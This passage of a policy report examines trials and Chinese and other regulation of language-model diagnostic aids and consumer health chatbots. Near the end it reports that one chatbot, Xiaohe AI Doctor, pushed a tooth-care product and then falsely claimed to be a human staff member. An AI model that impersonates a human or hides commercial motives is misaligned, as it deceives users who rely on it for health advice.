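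The sources strongly influenced the doctors. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged the support, so the sources may not fully explain the difference. But the result raises a concern about the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check, because a quoted guideline that only seems to fit might make a wrong answer more persuasive.

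In studies of pathologists, the rate of harm from AI advice depends on what one counts. In a randomised trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI advice led to harm, by a strict definition, in 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its wrong suggestions led to harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. The AI changed their minds in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. Time pressure didn't make changes for the worse more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

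### Trials in China

Chinese doctors are using language models before there is strong evidence that they help patients. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* reports that 64.3% of general practitioners surveyed in Zhejiang said they actively used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that hospitals can run on their own computers. In *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 353 studies of the model from January to November 2025. They rated two-thirds as low-quality evidence and 24 as high-quality, and found no prospective randomised trial of outcomes that matter to patients.

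Many of these studies used invented cases or old records. For example, *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated how DeepSeek helped interns diagnose 200 critically ill adults at one hospital in Guangzhou. The study was retrospective, so the model's suggestions couldn't change anyone's treatment. A Chinese team reviewed trials of language models in digestive disease and found that most were exploratory and took place at a single centre, according to KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare*.

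Randomised trials with real patients have mostly tested chatbots that talk to the patient. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. PreA asks about symptoms, suggests preliminary diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for the specialist who sees the patient next. This design is good for testing the handover between patient and specialist, but it is less useful for judging whether the chatbot's own diagnoses are safe to act on, because a specialist takes over. An overlapping team, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), ran another randomised trial, in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. Basu (2026), in a commentary on PreA, writes that evidence from live care is still scarce and that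 the existing trials are narrow.

*AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare* (Lin and Yuan, 2026) describes a trial now under way in all 140 villages of a mountainous county in Guizhou. This trial comes much closer to the sample product. Lin and Yuan registered it on 2 August 2026, nine days before its planned start. In 70 villages, village doctors receive training and Ant AFu, an AI health assistant from Ant Group. In 35 of those 70, residents are also encouraged to use the app. The other 70 villages carry on as before and get the training afterwards.

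Lin and Yuan plan to measure how many patients the doctors see, how well they diagnose and prescribe, and whether patients recover. They will check case records, phone patients, and send trained actors to the clinics unannounced. Each actor presents the same illness at every clinic they visit, so the researchers know the right answer. Later, they will take the app away from some doctors to see whether any improvement lasts.

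The trial could give China its first good evidence on village care, but it is too small to rule out rare harm. The team expects to follow about 1,400 patients, roughly 700 of them in villages whose doctors have the app. If the advice seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about an even chance that no case appeared in the trial. The trial is registered to end in September 2028. Published trials that measure patient outcomes in county hospitals are still hard to find.

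### Which endpoints would help a regulator

A regulator reviewing the sample product would want to know whether it helps county doctors make better decisions, especially about dangerous diseases, and how often it leads them to make mistakes. Each of these studies provides only part of that evidence.

| Study | Main endpoint | What a regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Errors in the records of real visits | Proof that better records meant better care |
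| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | Results for each serious disease, over a longer period |
| Bean and colleagues | Conditions and next steps chosen by the public | Results with people who are actually ill |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answers before and after seeing AI advice | The same measurement in real care |
| Lin and Yuan | Patients seen, quality of care and recovery | Results, and enough patients to detect rare harm |

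Treatment failure is the endpoint closest to what patients care about, but it combines results for all illnesses. About 60% of the patients in the Kenyan trial had a fever or an infection, and most people with such illnesses recover whatever the clinician does. A program could miss every case of lung cancer without changing the overall failure rate much. Fourteen days is also too short to reveal some errors, since a man whose cough is caused by tuberculosis may feel no worse two weeks after going home with the wrong antibiotic.

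Diagnostic accuracy fits device law better, since Chinese reviewers already ask for sensitivity and specificity. The trials with written cases measure accuracy well, but they give the doctor all the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed texts or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor has to ask about symptoms such as weight loss before the doctor or the software can use them.

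Visit length is easy to measure but not very useful on its own, because a longer visit may simply mean that the clinician dealt with the AI's warnings. AI Consult added more than three minutes to a visit in the first Kenyan study, but in the randomised trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

Patients' later behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. An AI maker that used repeat visits to measure success could therefore count careless prescribing as good care.

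The most useful trial for the sample product would use the structure of the Kenyan study and the endpoint from Chanda and colleagues. Researchers would randomly assign county doctors to work with or without the product and follow patients until tests had settled the diagnosis. Doctors in the AI group would write down their own diagnosis before seeing the product's list, so that researchers could count how many errors it corrected and how many it caused. Researchers would again need to report results for the most dangerous diseases separately. If the maker wanted to sell the product without requiring doctors to write down a diagnosis first, the trial would need another group that used it that way, because that step may itself protect doctors from bad advice.

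### How far a doctor's review protects patients

Makers and regulators often rely on the doctor as the final safeguard, and some evidence supports this. The dermatologists corrected almost five times as many answers as they changed from right to wrong, and neither Kenyan study traced any harm to the program's advice. A doctor also examines the patient and notices things nobody has typed in. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that diagnosing from incomplete information is still a core clinical skill, and the trouble Bean's participants had supports him.

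But how well this safeguard works depends on how good the software is. Suppose that a county doctor working alone would be right for 700 of 1,000 patients, that the sample product's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, and that the doctor behaves like the dermatologists. They accepted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a correct answer in 35.4% of the cases where the model was wrong.

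| Product is right in | Errors corrected | Errors caused | Net change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of cases | 164 | 37 | +127 |
| 60% of cases | 116 | 99 | +17 |
| 40% of cases | 77 | 149 | −72 |

Under these assumptions, the doctor does worse with the product than without it if the product's accuracy is below about 56%. A model that is right 85% of the time overall could easily fall below that on a few rare diseases, and the doctor could not tell from the screen. Real doctors may also grow less careful after months of good advice.

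Review can also fail when doctors don't use sound advice from AI, and clinicians in Kenya left a good deal of it unused. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but didn't automatically do better than the AI alone. A doctor's signature is therefore weak evidence that the combined decision was better than the doctor or the AI could have made alone. This isn't a good reason to remove the doctor, because somebody still has to collect the facts.

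Omissions are even harder for doctors to catch. A doctor can reject a wrong dose shown on the screen, but has to think of a missing test independently. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

A maker that lists the doctor's review as a safety measure should therefore have to show how well that review works. It could test this by planting errors in written cases, since planting them in the care of real patients would be unethical. For example, it could give county doctors the record of the man with the cough, remove tuberculosis from the product's list, and count how many still order the sputum test. The regulator could set a pass mark beforehand, and a product that fell short would need a better safeguard than a doctor's review, such as a fixed rule that suggests the test for any cough lasting more than two weeks.

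## Who may diagnose and prescribe when a hospital uses a language model

The doctor's review, whatever its weaknesses, is the safeguard Chinese law relies on. The National Health Commission (NHC) limits how hospitals use AI, and these limits apply even to the text-only version of the sample product, which isn't a medical device in China.

### What the rules for online care forbid

The most explicit limits are in *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）*, the rules for online care that the NHC and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued in February 2022. Under Article 13, a doctor must pass an identity check before seeing a patient, and AI software may not "impersonate or replace the doctor" in providing care. Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally and strictly forbids "using artificial intelligence and the like to automatically generate prescriptions".

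The ban responded to online prescriptions written to match drugs that customers had already chosen. China had more than 1,700 internet hospitals by the end of 2021, and a newspaper reported in June 2022 that some sites worked this way, sometimes using AI software to write the prescriptions. A prescription is supposed to stop people from taking a drug that could harm them, which it can't do if it is written to fit the purchase. The rules therefore also forbid tying doctors' pay to drug sales and supplying a drug before the doctor has prescribed it.

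Hospitals that offer online care must explain its risks and get the patient's consent. They must keep the medical record for at least 15 years, and the chats, audio and video for at least three. They must also give the provincial regulator a data connection so it can trace what happened. The rules encourage provinces to use AI to look for unreasonable care in these data.

All of this applies only to online care, which the 2018 measures *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）* limit to family-doctor services and follow-up visits for some common and chronic diseases. The patient has to show records with a definite diagnosis. If the doctor decides it is really a first visit, the online consultation must stop. A man who has taken the same blood pressure pills for years qualifies, but the man with the three-week cough doesn't, because nobody has diagnosed him yet.

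The wording of the 2022 rules therefore doesn't cover a county doctor who uses the sample product with the patient in the room, but there is a good argument that the same limits apply. 姚, a health journalist who interviewed people involved with the rules, quotes Du Yuantai, vice-president of Beijing Hospital, as saying that the rules extended existing requirements for physical hospitals to online care. If he is right, the limits on software in a ward are at least as strict as those online. The law firm Fangda, in Chambers, also presents the bans as general limits on AI in health care and says a qualified professional must make the final diagnosis.

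| What the software does | Online care | Care in person |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a prescription that the doctor wrote | Not forbidden | Encouraged by the NHC |
| Suggests a drug, and the doctor writes the prescription | Not forbidden | Encouraged by the NHC |
| Fills in a prescription for the doctor to sign | Unclear | Unclear |
| Issues the prescription itself | Forbidden | Forbidden, on Fangda's reading |

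The unclear cases matter most because a hospital can easily connect a language model to its prescription form. Read literally, the ban covers any prescription that software fills in, even if a doctor signs it. A hospital could reply that a doctor who considers the draft before signing it has issued the prescription personally. Whether that is true would depend on how the doctor works. A doctor who signs 200 drafts in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, and it would be hard to call those prescriptions personal decisions.

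### Why Hunan's ban drew attention

In February 2025 authorities in Hunan province told online health providers not to use AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and to send their prescriptions through the province's electronic prescription centre for medical insurance. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* links the timing to a rush by hospitals across the country to install DeepSeek. On 21 February, for example, Fuyang People's Hospital in Anhui announced that it would use the model to analyse cases and help improve diagnosis and treatment plans.

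Hunan's ban repeated a national rule that was already three years old. Beijing's health commission had also drafted a similar ban in August 2023 (Liang, 2023, *Beijing to ban AI generated online medical prescriptions*). The Hunan notice did not stop the Fuyang hospital or others like it from using DeepSeek as an aid. Wei Zining, who directs a research institute on AI in hospital management, told a Chengdu newspaper that doctors could use AI to read images, organise data and draw up treatment plans, as long as it didn't replace them.

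The prescription centre may do more than the repeated ban. If all online prescriptions pass through one system, officials can look for a doctor who issues them impossibly fast, but they would still miss a doctor who approves AI drafts at a normal pace without reading them.

### The push to install AI everywhere

While these limits stayed in place, the government urged hospitals to use more AI. In November 2025 the NHC, the national planning commission, the industry ministry, and the administrations for traditional Chinese medicine and disease control published *关于促进和规范“人工智能+医疗卫生”应用发展的实施意见*, a set of policy opinions dated 20 October.

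The opinions set two deadlines:

- By 2027, health institutions should widely use AI to support primary care doctors, help specialists make decisions and serve patients. China should also have a group of large models and agents for particular diseases and specialties.
- By 2030, nearly all primary care should have AI support for diagnosis and treatment. Hospitals at the second of China's three levels and above should commonly use AI to read images and support treatment decisions.

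The opinions list 24 uses in eight areas, and the sample product fits several of them. AI is to help primary care doctors diagnose patients, tell similar diseases apart and check prescriptions. Large medical centres are to develop decision support for children's diseases, mental illness, cancer and rare diseases. Software that reads medical images should progress from finding one disease to finding several in the same organ. The list also includes software that asks patients about their symptoms before a visit.

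The safeguards are much less specific. Officials are to grade AI products by user, purpose and risk, set up a formal filing system for medical large models, and test and monitor how these models affect the quality of care and privacy. Regulators still have to write the rules for this. The opinions set no maximum error rate and don't require a hospital to run a trial before it installs a model.

The deadlines also set targets for how many places have AI, not for whether patients do better. The 2027 deadline for wide use will pass before the trial with village doctors in Guizhou ends. The government does have a reason to hurry. Family doctors in China handle everything from registering residents to following up chronic disease, with heavy paperwork and too few staff, according to Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026). A village with no specialist has little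 to gain from waiting for perfect evidence. But officials could have made the later deadline depend on the trials' results.

The NHC does not appear to have issued a rule in 2026 specifically for language models in hospitals. In June it encouraged urban community clinics to try AI for diagnosis, prescription checks and writing records from speech, according to GMT8 Press' *National Health Commission* (2026). The closest thing to a new rule is a draft healthcare guide from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee. It would require doctors to review and confirm AI diagnoses and treatment plans. Hospitals would have to tell patients how far AI was involved, and patients could refuse it, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). Comments closed on 24 June.

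The Fujian Health Commission's *2026年国家医疗随机监督抽查计划*, a copy of the national plan for random inspections, covers prescriptions, medical records, online care and leaks of patient data. But an ordinary prescription carries the doctor's signature whether the doctor chose the drug or accepted the software's suggestion, so inspectors would also need the software's log to tell which happened.

### How far hospitals have gone

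By August 2026, AI decision support for general practitioners had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. CCTV News' *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026) attributes these figures to an NHC official. These places make up roughly a third of China's county-level areas. The figures count places, so a county where a few doctors tried the software once might count as much as one where everybody uses it daily. They also don't separate language models from older programs.

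Large hospitals often build their own systems. Shanghai's East Hospital, which built Med-Go, is developing more than 40 agents for tasks such as outpatient consultations and record review, according to China Daily. West China Hospital's system combines more than ten general models with over 50 specialised ones, so a doctor there may not know which model produced a particular answer.

Smaller hospitals tend to get their language models from companies or larger hospitals. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes a county hospital in Nanpi, Hebei, that uses a large medical AI model in patient care and is building a network to share test results, images and diagnostic suggestions with local clinics. The sample product is meant for hospitals like this one.

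Some systems deal directly with patients. Ant AFu, the assistant in the Guizhou trial, is used alongside doctors in more than 40 cities. Xinhua reported that more than 5 million residents had used it by mid-August. A community health centre in Beijing's Fengtai district uses an "AI home doctor" that monitors patients with chronic diseases and passes high-risk cases to their own doctor.

The city of Wuxi uses AI to choose people for cancer checks. Residents answer questions in an app or by talking to an AI voice system, and those at high risk go to one of 49 institutions for scans or other examinations. The city's health commission says this has greatly raised the cancer detection rate in the high-risk group. A higher rate is expected in a group chosen for its risk, so it shows that the questions identify high-risk people reasonably well, but not how many cancers the system missed among everyone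 else.

### How a hospital's own system avoids device registration

The simplest way for a hospital to use a language model is to install a downloadable one such as DeepSeek on its own servers, connect it to the text in its medical records and write instructions for it. If the system reads only notes and report conclusions, the hospital does not have to register it.

A hospital that adds CT images to the system can't count on the same treatment. Even if the hospital sells nothing, Chinese law also penalises the use of unregistered Class II and III devices. The penalties include confiscation, fines and suspension of business, and authorities have already punished the use of unregistered AI medical software, according to Fangda in Chambers. Building the software in-house therefore does not clearly exempt the hospital. If the system also analyses laboratory values, the hospital has the same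 reason as a commercial maker to ask for an official ruling.

A 2017 health ministry norm, *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范*, is much stricter about how hospitals use diagnostic AI. At least two doctors with five years' relevant experience must make the decision and issue the diagnostic opinion, so a county hospital with one doctor on duty at night couldn't comply. Doctors who use the technology normally need six months of training, and the hospital has to use approved products, keep data on every case and follow up patients.

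The norm may not apply to the sample product, though, because it covers only AI that a clinical trial has shown to be effective and that has a major influence on decisions. Read literally, it exempts untested products from the strict conditions that tested ones must meet. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they were writing before hospitals could download a general model and use it for diagnosis. It is also unclear how much of the norm remains in force, although Fangda's August 2026 guide still describes its consent requirement as current.

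**Ethics review.** National measures from 2023 require organisations doing research in ethically sensitive fields to have an ethics committee. Highly autonomous AI that affects health or safety needs a further review by outside experts. Fangda writes in Chambers that hospitals are also expected to review decision support software, but the duty is clearest for research. A hospital that gives the sample product to half its doctors and compares the results is plainly doing research, while one that gives it to every doctor and measures nothing can call this ordinary care. The second hospital exposes more patients and learns less. According to Xinhua, the ethical guidelines of August 2026 also cover only research, specifically on medical images, and they let participants withdraw at any time and forbid exaggerating a model's performance.

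**Consent.** The rules explicitly require doctors to tell patients about AI in only a few situations, such as before an invasive examination that relies on AI diagnosis or an operation with a surgical robot. The patient then signs a consent form. Privacy law also requires the hospital to tell patients why and how it processes their data, and to get their separate consent before sharing the data with a company to develop AI. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) treats the doctor's duty to inform as a separate legal problem. The TC260 draft would settle much of this problem by giving every patient the right to refuse. To honour a refusal, the hospital would need a way to stop the sample product from reading that patient's record, because many such systems start as soon as the doctor opens the file.

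The rule that chats must be kept for three years applies to online care. For care in person, the hospital should at least store the model's version, the text it received, its answer and what the doctor then did. Without these records, nobody can work out later whether a mistake came from the product or the doctor.

In March 2025, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences also released voluntary guidance for hospitals, an expert consensus on installing DeepSeek. A commentary from Shenzhen's health commission on governing medical AI describes it as a practical guide.

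### If the product and the doctor both miss tuberculosis

Suppose the man with the cough has tuberculosis, but the sample product lists only pneumonia and lung cancer. The doctor agrees, prescribes an antibiotic and orders a repeat scan in six weeks. The man doesn't come back for three months, and by then the disease has destroyed part of his lung.

He can bring a malpractice claim against the hospital. China has no special liability law for AI, so he has to prove the usual four things, as Fangda sets them out in Chambers:

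- *A wrongful act.* The doctor didn't order a sputum test.
- *Damage.* He has lost part of his lung.
- *Causation.* Earlier treatment would have saved it. The hospital may answer that the disease had already done some of the damage before his first visit, and that he missed his scan.
- *Fault.* A competent doctor would have ordered the test. This is usually the hardest part to prove.

The hospital can't defend itself by showing that the software agreed with the doctor. Chinese law has no "safe harbour" for doctors who follow AI, and the hospital must independently check the software's conclusion against the medical standards of the time. A three-week cough with a shadow in the upper lung is a familiar sign of tuberculosis, so the man has a fairly strong case.

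If the product had listed tuberculosis and the doctor had ignored it, the log would help the man prove fault. Doctors who know this may order a test for every disease on the list. Some patients would benefit, but many would pay for tests they didn't need.

The man could also claim that the product was defective. Whom he can sue depends on what kind of product it is:

| System | Malpractice claim | Product claim |
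|---|---|---|
| Sold to the hospital, not a device | Against the hospital | Against the maker or seller |
| Sold to the hospital as a device | Against the hospital | Against the maker, the seller or the hospital |
| Built by the hospital for its own use | Against the hospital | Doubtful |

The difference between the first two rows comes from China's Civil Code, as Fangda describes it. If a device is defective, the patient can claim directly from the hospital, which can then recover the money from the maker. This helps patients who don't know who made the software. The sample product isn't a device if it reads only text, so the man would then have to find and sue the maker or seller himself, unless the hospital caused the defect.

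The last row is an inference. Chinese law defines a product mainly by whether somebody makes it for sale. A system that a hospital builds only for its own doctors may not count as a product, which would leave the patient with only a malpractice claim. If the hospital charges other hospitals for the system, it could count as a product.

In any product liability claim, the patient bears most of the burden of proof. A court would first ask whether the product violated a standard. If it didn't, experts would examine the algorithm to see whether an obvious improvement could have prevented the harm. The maker's failure to give a necessary warning can also count as a defect.

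Fangda says this examination is possible because AI diagnosis in China is not yet a "black box". That is hard to accept for a language model, because experts can inspect every number in the network and still not know why it left out tuberculosis. They would learn more by running the man's record through the same version many times. If most of the answers left out tuberculosis, the experts could point to a fixed rule for long coughs as an obvious improvement. If only one did, the maker could fairly say that no diagnostic tool is perfect.

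The man can't run this test himself because the hospital has his record and the log, and the maker has the old version of the model, if it still exists. The maker will also argue that the doctor made the decision, so its product didn't cause the harm. Contracts between hospitals and AI suppliers usually make the hospital responsible for the final diagnosis, and some require it to carry insurance. This gives the maker less financial reason to fix errors that a doctor was supposed to catch.

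Lawmakers could have courts presume that the model was defective unless its maker proved otherwise. Patients would win more easily, but makers would also pay for some harm that a careful doctor should have prevented, and a small company might stop selling to county hospitals. Lawmakers could solve much of the problem with a narrower rule that presumes a defect only when the maker or hospital failed to keep the log and the version of the model that the doctor used.

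### Taiwan's voluntary guideline

Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare has a guideline, *醫療機構應用生成式人工智慧指引* (29 May 2026), on how hospitals and clinics should manage generative AI that they use to write records, support decisions, draft office documents or talk to patients. It is administrative guidance, so hospitals may depart from it. The ministry left out AI agents that make decisions and act on them, because their safety and legal status are still unsettled.

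Before installing a system, the hospital puts a qualified person or unit in charge, lists its AI products and grades their risks. The grade depends on how reliable the system is and how much it affects care. If the main purpose is diagnosis or treatment, the hospital must also consider whether the software is a medical device. In Taiwan, that question would arise immediately for the sample product, even in its text-only version.

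The hospital then tests the system on typical cases, with a pass mark set in advance. It tries a high-risk system first in a separate test environment and then in a few departments, and decides beforehand which results would lead it to expand or stop the system's use. The contract should require the supplier to name the underlying language model and its version, which would deal with one of the problems in the tuberculosis case.

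Once the system is in use, the hospital tracks its errors and how often doctors correct its output. A qualified health professional keeps final responsibility. The hospital should also tell patients and their families what the AI does and what its limits are. If a patient refuses to let an AI system record a consultation, the recording has to stop.

Taiwan's guideline is more useful to a hospital manager than a ban on replacing doctors because it gives practical steps to follow. The ministry can also revise it quickly as the technology changes. But it is voluntary, so the hospitals most likely to follow it are those that were already careful, and a small clinic with no computer staff can skip the testing. The ministry suggests that institutions share expertise, which would help such a clinic more than a longer checklist would.

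### Utah's pilot and the case for a ban

The US state of Utah has a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions for patients who already take a drug. China largely limits online care to people who already have a diagnosis, and many of them also want more of a drug they already take, but China requires a doctor to write each prescription.

Renewals are a sensible place to try this because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The software only has to check whether anything has changed, which is a much narrower job than the sample product's. Researchers can test the software by comparing its decisions with doctors' decisions. Patients also suffer when renewals are late.

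Suppose 10,000 people ask for a prescription renewal, and 100 of them should see a doctor first, for example because their kidneys have got worse. If doctors catch 95 of the 100 and the software catches 90, the software wrongly renews five more prescriptions. But if waiting for a doctor leaves 300 people without their pills for two weeks, the software could still do less harm overall, depending on the drug. Going two weeks without hay fever tablets is unpleasant, while stopping a blood thinner for that long can lead to a stroke. But blood thinners are also among the most dangerous drugs to renew wrongly.

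Many American doctors would object to letting AI prescribe on its own. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March calls for model legislation barring AI from replacing a doctor in prescribing or managing care. It also opposes independent licences for AI "providers". Doctors have a financial interest in keeping this work, but they may also notice weight loss or confusion that a prescription-renewal questionnaire would miss.

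China's ban also means that the patient always knows which doctor is responsible, and a regulator can enforce a simple ban more easily than a list of permitted drugs and conditions. The history of Chinese online pharmacies also supports the ban, because a company that earns money from each sale has a reason to make its software approve prescriptions. Shu Ting, one of the main drafters of the 2022 rules, told 姚 that new technology did not justify breaking professional standards.

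A drawback of China's ban is that a doctor has to approve even the safest renewal. If the doctor is too busy to think about it, the patient waits longer and gets little extra protection. China could find out how often this happens while keeping the ban. Online hospitals already have to keep their prescriptions and chats, so researchers could run renewal software on past cases, have other doctors judge the disagreements, and compare the software's mistakes with those of the doctors who signed the prescriptions.

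## Rules for chatbots that give health advice to the public

Someone who asks a health chatbot about a three-week cough at home decides for himself what to do next. China's rules for doctors hardly apply if no hospital is involved, and its medical device law may not apply either. Only the rules for public AI services clearly apply, and officials designed those mainly to keep illegal and harmful content off the internet.

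### When the 2023 measures apply

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures therefore apply to a patient app from launch, even if it is free, but normally not to a hospital's internal system.

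Providers must use lawful training data, protect what users type in, and take effective steps to make the answers more accurate and reliable. The measures set no minimum level of accuracy.

A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the CAC. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, shows the same filing duty in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic content. A chatbot that answers health questions doesn't obviously mobilise people, but companies that open a chatbot to the public generally file.

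If a supplier has already filed its model, an app built on that model can usually go through a simpler registration with the provincial internet regulator. A small company may therefore be able to launch a patient app using such a model without anyone repeating the main tests on the finished app.

### What the security assessment tests

For the tests, companies use GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

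| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content of each source of training data | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

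Most of the 31 risks, such as subversion, pornography, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, are unrelated to medicine. Two concern accuracy and apply to sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling. They are content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion, and content that has no gross error but doesn't help the user.

The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 20 for each of these two risks. Dangerous advice could also count as harm to someone's physical or mental health, a separate risk that needs another 20. If a company includes only the minimum for each risk, 60 of its 2,000 questions are about medical safety, and a random sample of 1,000 contains about 30 of them. A model that failed all 30 but passed the rest would score 97%, well above the pass mark.

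The maker of a health app can write many more medical questions, and a careful one would. But a reply fails only if it "grossly" contradicts common scientific knowledge. Suppose the app tells the man with the cough that he probably has bronchitis and should rest. This doesn't contradict common scientific knowledge, because most coughs clear up with rest. A reply that recommends bleach for tuberculosis would fail, but one that leaves out the sputum test would probably pass.

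The other checks don't fill this gap. The 5% limit on training data covers 29 of the risks but not the two about accuracy, so a website full of outdated treatment advice could pass unless assessors judged that it endangered health. Assessors also check for technical measures to improve accuracy and for safeguards that suit a medical service, but they do so by reading the company's documents.

Under the standard, a model may refuse only questions that are plainly extreme or that try to draw out illegal or harmful content, and it must answer all others. This creates a small problem for cautious medical chatbots, because it is unclear whether "please see a doctor" counts as an answer.

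None of these checks therefore measures clinical accuracy as a device trial does. This is understandable because the standard has to cover every public chatbot, from homework helpers to shopping assistants. Ant, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have to pass the tests, helped draft the standard.

### Labels and notices

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a label that users can see, such as a line beside a chatbot's reply, and another hidden in the file's metadata that platforms can detect. In April 2026, regulators punished three platforms for breaking the labelling rules, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The measures included warnings and orders to fix the problem, and regulators also penalised the individuals responsible.

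Users can see from a label where the advice came from, but not whether to trust it, because right and wrong answers carry the same label.

Under GB/T 45654-2025, the app must also prominently state its intended users and purpose, and explain its limits somewhere easy to find. The company must give users a convenient way to stop it from training AI on what they type, a useful protection for people describing their symptoms. The standard suggests that opting out take no more than four clicks.

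### Afu and its 150 million users

Ant Group's Afu, the assistant in the Guizhou village trial, is the largest Chinese example. The company launched it in June 2025 as AQ. That December, Ant Group reported 15 million monthly users and more than 5 million health questions a day. By December 2026, the app was answering about 20 million questions a day, and 55% of its users lived in third-tier cities or smaller places, according to 钛媒体's *阿福App国际版已在非洲地区上线*. An international version had just launched in Africa.

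快科技's *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病* (2026) reports 150 million cumulative users for the app 阿福, which doesn't mean that monthly use grew tenfold. At 20 million answers a day, an app that gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers would do so 2,000 times a day.

In November Ant added video calls, in which the model analyzes video of the user's problem and live doctors can step in. A reporter tried this with a skin complaint for Yicai Global's *Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos*. Afu prompted the reporter for more details while it analyzed the skin, then gave health management suggestions "for reference".

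Afu's video function is more likely to fall under Chinese medical device law than its typed questions are, because pictures used for diagnosis can count as device data. Ant presents the result as health advice, but if the app told a user that a red patch looked like eczema, that would be hard to distinguish from a diagnosis.

Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, says AI's greater value is in keeping people from getting ill. Yicai Global reports that the company sees prevention as a huge market with few rivals. Describing the app in terms of prevention also keeps diagnosis and treatment out of its stated purpose.

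Afu also offers AI "avatars" of doctors. Patients already use such avatars for health advice, according to 经济日报's *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (2026). An avatar that answers under a real doctor's name comes close to the impersonation that the 2022 rules for online care forbid. The provider could argue that the avatar gives health information, not medical care. But patients may not notice the difference, and they have more reason to trust an answer that seems to come from their own doctor.

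Another set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI that imitates a human personality and maintains an emotional relationship with the user. Platforms may not manipulate users' feelings to push them into unreasonable decisions, and must respond when someone is in extreme distress. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (科技日报, 2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University said that question-answering tools fall outside these rules. But a health assistant can be hard to classify. Ant has called Afu an "AI health companion", and people who start with a medical question may keep using it for comfort.

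### From a sore tongue to a one-click purchase

Several shopping and delivery platforms now let users describe a symptom, get a recommended product and buy it immediately. Shanghai Observer's *AI问诊荐药再到一键下单* (2026) describes how a Mr Chen told one of these services in August that the tip of his tongue was red and burning. Within seconds, the service recommended a mouth spray and gave him a link to buy it. The spray hurt for several minutes because it contained alcohol, which was unsuitable for his damaged skin.

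The page had carried a small notice that the content was AI-generated and for reference only. Mr Chen found no way to complain in the service, and the platform's online staff told him they mainly handled food deliveries. He eventually settled for a 200-yuan voucher. The ban on AI prescriptions gives little protection here because it doesn't cover products sold without a prescription.

A service called Xiaohe AI Doctor contradicted itself about how serious a user's toothache was and recommended a tooth-care product. When the user, a Mr Hu, challenged it, the chatbot apologised and said there was a marketing agreement with the product's maker. It then claimed to be a human agent, gave a staff number and offered to help him get compensation. The company behind the service told him that neither the agreement nor the employee existed.

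Some platforms repeat "for reference only" after every answer, while others show it once. Most put the details in an agreement that users accept when they first log in. Cui Lili of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics told the newspaper that such a notice does not exempt a platform from liability in every case. In her view, a page that responds to symptoms by recommending a drug and showing an order button clearly has the features of a consultation.

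### What the CAC enforced in 2026

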